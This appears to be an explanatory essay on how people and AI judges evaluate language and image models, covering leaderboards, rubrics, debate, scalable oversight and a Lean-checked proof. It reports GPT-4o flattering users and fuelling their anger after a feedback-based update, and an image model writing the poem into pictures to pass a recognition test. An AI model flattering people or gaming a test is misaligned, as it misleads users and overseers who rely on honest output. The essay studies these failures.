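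The ordinary version agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time in one test, so flattery hasn't disappeared from newer models. Developers can reduce it, though. Anthropic has reported that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower for sycophancy than Claude Opus 4.1. Shapira and colleagues say that flattery tends to increase with a model's size, but *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such failures, concludes that the trend depends on the setting. According to the survey, Shapira and colleagues' own result shows that RLHF can increase or decrease flattery, depending on the bias in the comparisons.

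### The update that users liked

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Four days later, it began withdrawing the update because the model's responses had become too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

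OpenAI had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. This and other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. This is the company's own explanation, and it didn't publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the buttons.

Before OpenAI released the new version, automatic tests looked good and a small number of users in a trial seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery that might have confirmed their concern, and it went ahead because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI had given more weight to the larger group, whose members were answering a different question, since a thumbs-up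 shows that a user liked an answer, not that it was good for her. In its first statement, as quoted by 9to5Mac, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Flattery may also depend on who gives the verdicts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that it is worst when the person who wrote the request also judges the answer, because she will favour answers that share her misconceptions. A paid rater judging somebody else's request may not share them. If the conjecture is right, thumbs-up clicks and votes on Arena are both risky material for training. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' feedback has made commercial models mislead people, but they doubt that we can learn much from Wen and colleagues' experiment about training on the verdicts of paid raters.

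### Keeping the best of 27

Developers can also target a leaderboard by entering many versions of a model and publishing only the one that scores highest. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied about 2 million votes on Chatbot Arena and found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Google had tested ten, and no university laboratory had tested any. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard.

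To see how much luck could contribute, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. On Arena's scale, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so a 17-point lead corresponds to a win rate of 52.4%. The copies are identical, so under the selection formula the whole lead is error. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, and some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

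In *Our response*, Arena objects that the two copies' margins of error overlap, so the gap between their scores should not have been treated as meaningful. That is correct, but a developer who publishes only the better score still benefits from the gap. Arena also rejects the paper's simulation, in which private testing raised the best score considerably. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the increase (about 100 points from ten versions in one place, and about 50 points from twenty in another), and Arena points out that they depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ. Arena calculates that the inflation is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, equivalent to a win rate of 51.6%, and that new votes gradually remove it. For developers that test more than ten versions at once, Arena promised to mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come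 in. It also said that any developer may test as many versions as Arena's system has capacity for.

Collecting new votes corrects for luck, but not for a preference that voters share. Meta's entry on the leaderboard turned out to be a version customised "to optimize for human preference", according to an Arena statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. The Decoder reports that the ordinary version of the same model did much worse when it was added to the leaderboard.

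Singh and colleagues also trained models on different amounts of data from Arena. When Arena data made up 70% of the training mix, a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena users' requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The benefits on other tasks were limited. Arena replies that the result doesn't carry over to its human voters, because ArenaHard has only 500 fixed requests and an AI judge. The result may not carry over exactly, but it suggests that a model can get much better at pleasing one audience without improving much elsewhere.

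### Does popular taste narrow what models write?

In *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that training on popular taste makes models' writing monotonous. Developers ask which output most people prefer, and treat disagreement as noise instead of learning what different people like. They also judge each output separately, so nothing penalizes a model for writing much the same poem every time.

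The mathematics of RLHF shows how this could happen. Suppose a model writes poems in ten styles equally often, and readers prefer rhyming quatrains to each of the other styles 60% of the time. The training formula would raise the share of quatrains from 10% to 46% at β = 5 and 86% at β = 10, where a higher β means that training favors the preferred style more strongly. In each comparison 40% of readers preferred the other style, but at β = 10 only 14% of the poems would be in any style other than quatrains.

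Davis's findings fit this account, since nearly all of ChatGPT's poems had the same few rhyme schemes and lay readers liked the poems. But the findings don't show that ratings caused the sameness. Gwern thinks that ChatGPT has worse taste than the original GPT-3, and that the image generator DALL·E 3 has worse taste than DALL·E 2. Those models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show whether ratings are the cause.

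Gwern also provides some of the best evidence that the narrowing need not be permanent. The songwriting service Suno used to produce lyrics with monotonously regular rhymes, until the company decided this was a problem and trained a better lyrics model. Midjourney's pictures had a recognisable house style, and the company added settings that let users tone it down or adapt it to their own taste. Chakrabarty and colleagues' fine-tuned excerpts also sounded much less like AI writing than the prompted ones. Gwern concludes that the problem is fairly easy to solve, but that few companies have a reason to bother because poets are a much smaller market than programmers.

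Popular taste could shift towards the models' style. Gwern describes people who write like ChatGPT and say they learned to write from it. If readers come to expect that style, they will rate it even more highly.

Researchers could test this directly by training copies of one model on readers' ratings with different values of β, then having each copy write 100 poems in response to the same request. If the copies trained harder on the ratings used fewer forms, images and words, that training would be the cause. Researchers could then show readers ten poems at a time from each copy, instead of one, and see whether readers still preferred the copy trained hardest on their ratings.

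## Can experts, rubrics, AI judges or formal checks make up for the weaknesses?

Better judging would improve both the rankings and the models trained on human verdicts. Most of the proposed remedies address only one weakness. A rubric, for instance, can get judges to agree without making their verdicts more accurate.

### Rubrics and trained judges

A rubric can replace a broad question such as "Is this a good picture?" with narrower ones and define each score. In *TangPoetryBench*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) used a rubric to evaluate 1,280 AI-generated illustrations of classical Chinese poems. Five experts helped write the rubric, and then they and 186 other people scored qualities such as technical standard, historical accuracy and whether the picture conveyed the poem's emotion. When several people rated the same picture, their scores were within one level of each other 84% of the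 time on average. The figure was 96% for safety (the absence of inappropriate content) and 73–75% for emotion and overall impression.

Those figures are less impressive than they look. Emotion seems to have had four levels, and two people choosing among four levels at random would be within one level of each other 62.5% of the time.

Judges also agreed most about safety, the quality least related to their overall impression of a picture (a correlation of 0.16). Scores for the poem's central image and its emotion were much more closely related to overall impression (0.67 and 0.58). This is partly because nearly every picture was safe, so safety scores varied too little to show much disagreement or a strong correlation. Still, a researcher who kept only the criteria on which judges agreed would drop emotion first. Hu and colleagues kept it but gave every quality equal weight in the total, in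 case a future model fails at something that today's models do well. The average total was 85 out of 100, compared with 69 for overall impression.

A bad rubric could make judges agree perfectly on the wrong verdict. Suppose a rubric gives a poem one point for rhyming, one for a regular metre and one for naming an emotion. Two teachers could apply it identically, and both would score ChatGPT's rhyming quatrains above Walt Whitman's free verse.

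Training judges together carries a similar risk. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* describes how three experts rated 1,600 summaries in two rounds and saw each other's first scores before the second. Their agreement (alpha) rose from 0.41 to 0.71. But suppose two experts had given a summary a 4 and the third had given it a 2 because she had noticed a false date. Alpha would rise if she improved the rating by convincing the others to lower their scores, but it would also rise if she made the rating worse by raising hers to fit in.

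Rubrics seem to work best when someone can say in advance exactly what a good answer contains, as with the pass/fail criteria in *MKA*. Rubrics didn't help the lawyers in Yang and colleagues' experiment identify the better document.

### How well can an AI judge match people?

AI judges are much cheaper than people, and they can score thousands of outputs without getting tired. Researchers usually validate an AI judge by having it score outputs that people have already scored and measuring how closely the scores match.

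Noise in the human scores limits how close the match can be. If a panel's average scores have a certain reliability, then a judge who knew the true quality of every output could expect a correlation of only

highest expected correlation = √reliability

The three experts' average relevance scores for those 1,600 summaries had a reliability of 0.71, so even a perfect judge's scores would correlate with them at only about 0.84. The limit would be 0.67 with a single expert's scores.

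The largest AI judge in the study correlated with the experts about equally well on relevance (0.59) and on whether a summary was consistent with its article (0.61). But the experts scored consistency so reliably that the limit, the correlation a perfect judge could have reached, was 0.98. The AI judge therefore reached only 62% of the limit on consistency, compared with 70% on relevance. The true limits are probably somewhat lower, because experts who see each other's scores may come to share the same errors.

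Inconsistent human verdicts also limit pairwise comparison. Repeat judgments in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggested that about one verdict in five went against the person's settled preference, so even an AI judge that predicted those preferences perfectly would match only about 80% of the recorded verdicts.

Averaging more people's scores raises the limit but doesn't show whether those people were measuring the right thing. Five crowd workers also rated the 1,600 summaries, using the same instructions as the experts. The table gives the range of correlations across four qualities.

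| Scores compared | With the experts' average | With the crowd workers' average |
|---|---|---|
| Largest AI judge | 0.43–0.61 | 0.03–0.07 |
| One member of the same panel, against the rest | 0.60–0.93 | 0.61–0.63 |
| The other panel's average | 0.01–0.07 | 0.01–0.07 |

The experts agreed with one another, and so did the crowd raters, but the two panels' scores were almost unrelated. A developer could truthfully report that this AI judge correlates with human ratings at 0.55 or at 0.04, depending on the panel. Increasing the model's size 64-fold raised its average correlation with the experts from 0.13 to 0.55, but its correlation with the crowd never rose above about 0.05. Correcting for noise wouldn't have exposed the problem, because both panels' averages were reliable.

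The study doesn't establish why the panels differed. The experts had more training but also a second round of scoring. All the AI judges came from one older model family, Qwen2.5. Even so, a claim that an AI judge "agrees with humans" means little without a description of those humans.

### A judge trained on Reddit votes

Stories are a harder test for an AI judge because there is no source article to check them against. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) used stories from a Reddit forum where people write fiction from a shared prompt and vote for what they like. In each of 2,480 pairs, the AI judge had to pick the story with more votes. Older posts have had longer to collect votes, so the researchers used only pairs in which the more popular story was newer. They also balanced the pairs for length, because the longer story had originally won 65% of the time.

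Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the ready-made models, picked the more popular story 73% of the time. Smaller models that the researchers trained on 43,827 earlier pairs of stories reached 78%, but models trained to give reasons before the verdict reached only 72%. The ready-made models all date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

The trained judge seems to have learned one audience's taste. Fein and colleagues tested it on five other collections of writing comparisons. It was right between 47% and 54% of the time on four of them, which is close to guessing, and 67% of the time on the fifth. Those collections consist largely of AI-generated or edited text, so they differ from the Reddit stories in the kind of text as well as in their readers.

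The researchers also had two OpenAI models write dozens of stories for each of 40 prompts, then used their trained judge to pick the best and worst for each prompt. When 46 people compared the two, they preferred the top-ranked story 56.4% of the time. Fein and colleagues take this to confirm that the judge works on new AI-written stories. The result is probably better than chance, but the margin is small for a comparison between the top and bottom stories. The stories may all have been about equally good, or the judge may have learned what Reddit users like in human stories, and these may have had little of it.

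Reddit votes are also a doubtful standard for good writing because, as Fein and colleagues acknowledge, they can depend on jokes, the time of posting or the writer's reputation. Even an AI judge that predicted the votes perfectly could therefore be a poor judge of writing.

### Three hundred pictures and one author

Some researchers validate an AI judge against a single person. In *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?*, Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026) built image generators from separate parts, each trained on one source, such as one artist's pictures. Anyone can then remove a source and see how the output changes. One AI judge decided whether each picture showed the character named in the prompt, and another checked pictures in which the generator had filled in missing parts of a cabinet.

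One of the authors then judged 300 of the outputs without seeing the AI's answers or which method had made each picture. The sample deliberately included many pictures on which two AI judges had disagreed. With a correction for that, the main AI judge agreed with the author on an estimated 85% of the character pictures (kappa 0.69). Agreement on the cabinets was 84%.

This was a careful check, but it used one person, who had also helped design the research. Murata and colleagues say that a single rater can't show how well people agree. If two people would agree on 86% of the pictures, the AI judge is about as good as a second person, but if they would agree on 99%, it makes many mistakes that a person wouldn't.

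The choice of AI judge also changed one of the results. With the main judge, a refinement raised the method's success rate from 57% to 64%. When Murata and colleagues used Gemma 3, a second AI judge, for the character check instead, the refinement made almost no difference. Gemma was more lenient, accepting an estimated 84% of the character pictures, compared with 60% for the main judge and 62% for the author.

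An AI judge can also collect evidence that it wasn't given. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes judges that run a program, open a file or look up the recommended dose of a drug before deciding. These checks can catch errors that aren't visible in the text, which no rubric can do. But the benefits were uneven when the survey compared five such judges on three tests. Those tests were mostly about preferences, and looking things up can't do much to show which of two answers people prefer.

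### Glasses that gave a face away

People can still notice faults that automatic scores miss. *Beyond FID* (Nierula, Melnik and colleagues, 2026) studied the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a standard score for image generators. A neural network extracts features from a batch of real pictures and a batch of generated ones, and a formula uses those features to measure how much the batches differ. A lower score is better. Twenty people saw 1,440 faces, half of them real, for about a third of a second each and said which were real.

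Faces from batches with better FID scores generally passed for real more often. But badly drawn glasses or strange skin revealed some faces from batches with excellent scores as fake, and well-drawn glasses made some faces from worse batches look real.

The comparison is slightly unfair to FID, which scores a whole batch of images and can't identify a flaw in one of them, such as a badly rendered pair of glasses. That is still a serious limitation for anyone who needs a single convincing face. The human judges weren't very consistent, with an alpha of 0.30, although they had little time to look.

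AI judges have had similar trouble. *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson, 2025) found that people could easily spot distorted human bodies, while the AI models of the time found this much harder. The models also reached their overall verdicts differently from people. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall ratings were closely related to whether a picture contained the requested objects, but people's were not. Newer models may be better at anatomy. But an AI judge with different priorities from people may match their overall verdicts only on pictures similar to those in the test, which is a reason to validate it on each quality separately.

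### Judges with an AI assistant

An AI can help a human judge instead of replacing her. It can write a critique that points out possible faults, as in the *VCap* experiment, where people only had to confirm omissions a model had proposed. Or two AIs can debate, each arguing for a different answer, and the human judge decides between them.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had people judge contested factual claims, including some about COVID-19. Debates between two AIs helped them more than advice from one AI. The gain was largest, at up to 15.2%, among people who already held mainstream beliefs, so debate gave less help to the people most likely to be wrong.

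*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about long stories that the AI debaters could read but the human judges couldn't. The judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time without help. Much of that gain may come just from learning something about the story, since judges who haven't read it have little information to base an answer on.

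A fairer comparison gives both groups some information. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people do the arguing. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% when a single adviser argued for an answer that might be wrong. With one adviser, nobody had a reason to point out the flaws in a misleading argument.

Earlier attempts were less successful. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, by Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), found that people were about equally accurate whether or not they saw the arguments. Debaters in the later experiments had longer exchanges, which may have given them more chance to expose a bad argument, but the experiments also differed in other ways.

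AI critiques can help people find faults. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model at OpenAI to criticise code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's critiques to those by human reviewers 63% of the time. The model also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could lead a reviewer to reject good code. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. In an earlier OpenAI study, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) found that people who saw a model's critiques noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries.

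Help can also make people too trusting. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues gave people an AI's recommendations with or without explanations. The explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct.

Most of these experiments used questions with known answers, so the researchers could measure accuracy. In a debate about a story, a quotation from the text can expose a false claim. If two AIs debated which of two poems is more moving, the judge would have no comparable evidence to test their claims against, and nobody could score her verdict for accuracy.

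### If the model is much stronger than its overseer

In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) modelled oversight as a contest between an overseer and a stronger model, to try to predict how well it will work as the gap in ability between them grows. They gave each side a rating for its skill at the contest, like a chess rating, and used the difference between the two ratings to calculate the overseer's chance of success. They assumed that this skill rises linearly with general ability, except at the bottom, where a model can't do the task at all, and at the top, where extra ability no longer helps.

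They fitted these lines to AI models playing four games, including a debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. They then calculated how often oversight would succeed if a trusted model checked a slightly stronger one, which then checked the next, and so on. With a total gap of 400 points in general ability, the success rate was 51.7% in the debate game and between 9.4% and 13.5% in the other three.

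Those numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. The overseers were AI models, so the results don't directly measure human judges. The forecast also assumes that the linear trends continue for models stronger than any in the experiment. It reduces general ability to a single number, but a human specialist who knows far less than a model overall may still know more about a particular subject, such as Portuguese payroll tax.

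### Can people tell which poem a picture shows?

Researchers can sometimes give people a task instead of asking for their opinion. For example, they test whether people can name the person in a facial composite or follow directions. Hu and colleagues showed judges each illustration next to four similar poems and asked which one it illustrated before having them score it. The judges chose correctly 79% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

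Matching an illustration to its poem has a right answer and needs no agreement about beauty, but it measures something narrower than quality. One of the poems is about soldiers who march to a distant frontier and don't come home. A picture of the moon, a mountain pass and some soldiers would be enough to identify it, even if the picture conveyed none of the poem's sadness. For another poem, about a court lady riding to the palace at dawn, everyone who saw either of two illustrations picked the right poem, but one illustration scored 1.0 for quality and the other 0.72.

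Across all the pictures, recognition correlated with rated quality at only 0.23. Seedream 4.5's pictures were the easiest to recognise, at 87%, but came third of four for quality. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the model's literal style. The weak correlation may also reflect how few people saw each picture. With 1,527 ratings for 1,280 pictures, most recognition scores are one person's right or wrong answer, so they are very noisy.

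The 79% may also be too high, because the researchers excluded people who did badly on the recognition task for quality control. A model could also cheat by writing the poem into the picture. Seedream did this in 36 of its 320 pictures, despite instructions not to include any text. Leaving those pictures out barely changed its score (86.6%), but a developer training a model on this task would have to watch for it.

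Recognition is therefore useful as a minimum test, although a picture that everybody can match to its poem may still be dull. People recognised highly rated pictures 85% of the time, so a picture that nobody can match is probably a poor illustration.

### How to check 17 million lines without reading them

In mathematics, computers can check the work. The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and is written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. A person reading one line per second, day and night, would need more than six months to read it. Lean's users certified it as correct the next day.

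In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Suppose a proof has established that every multiple of 4 is even and that 12 is a multiple of 4. If the next line is "12 is even", the checker confirms that it follows by a permitted rule. This check doesn't depend on why the number 12 matters or where the proof is going. If every step passes, the conclusion follows from the starting assumptions, however long the proof is.

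According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof met four conditions:

1. The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis is correct. It belongs to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it carefully.
2. The whole proof compiles, meaning that Lean can process it without errors. Dozens of people tried this and got the same result.
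3. The proof establishes that statement and not a similar one. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that relied only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that it matched what Alpöge had proved.
4. The steps are valid. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted them.

The checks also covered ways an invalid proof could pass. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that the Mathlib files were identical to the official ones, so nobody had changed a definition in them. The proof's main theorems rested only on Lean's three standard assumptions. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran separate checks on all 175,187 files and found no errors.

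A checking program can have bugs, and people found some in Lean's in August 2026. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that Lean's developers recommend several independent checkers because a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. He had just finished supervising work on a new checker, con-leche, which comes with a proof that its method can't accept a false theorem. According to de Moura (2026) in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Claude wrote both the checker and that proof. A fault in the software that runs con-leche could still cause a mistake, so Breitner also used AI to write a version in another programming language. Both versions accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

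### What people still had to read

No proof checker can tell whether a formal statement matches what its author meant. Suppose someone wants to prove the famous conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, but writes "two odd numbers" by mistake. That version is easy to prove, since any even number greater than 2 is 1 plus an odd number. A proof checker such as Lean would accept the proof, even though it has nothing to do with primes.

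This is why the first of the four conditions needed people. They only had to examine the statement and the definitions it uses, rather than all 17 million lines. The statement was also older than the proof. It came from a project to formalise this part of number theory, described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have worded it to make the proof easier.

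Lean code can pass the check without proving the paper's main theorem. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. The blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) warns that AI-generated code needs extra tests, which nobody had yet done systematically for many of these papers. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes the post as saying that about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code don't state the paper's main theorem in Lean. One paper proves a conjecture from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only an intermediate result. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise, but a reader who knew only that the code had passed could easily have assumed that the computer had checked the main result.

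A valid proof may also fail to show mathematicians why the result is true. Rubinstein has been using AI to help write a readable account of the Riemann proof. Two days after the proof came out, his draft ran to 265 pages and still relied on thirteen statements it didn't prove in readable form. Lean can't check whether the finished account will be clear or the ideas elegant. Mathematicians will have to judge that, and they may disagree.

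### Why there is no such check for a poem

A program can check whether a poem is a sonnet, but not whether it is moving. That would require an exact definition of "moving" that people accept as what they mean by the word. Mathematicians agree on what the Riemann hypothesis states, even those who once doubted it. Readers have no comparable definition of a moving poem, and an elegy that brings one reader to tears may bore another.

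A researcher could define a poem as moving if at least half of its readers cry. But how readers will feel can't be deduced from the text alone, so the researcher would have to show the poem to people and ask them.
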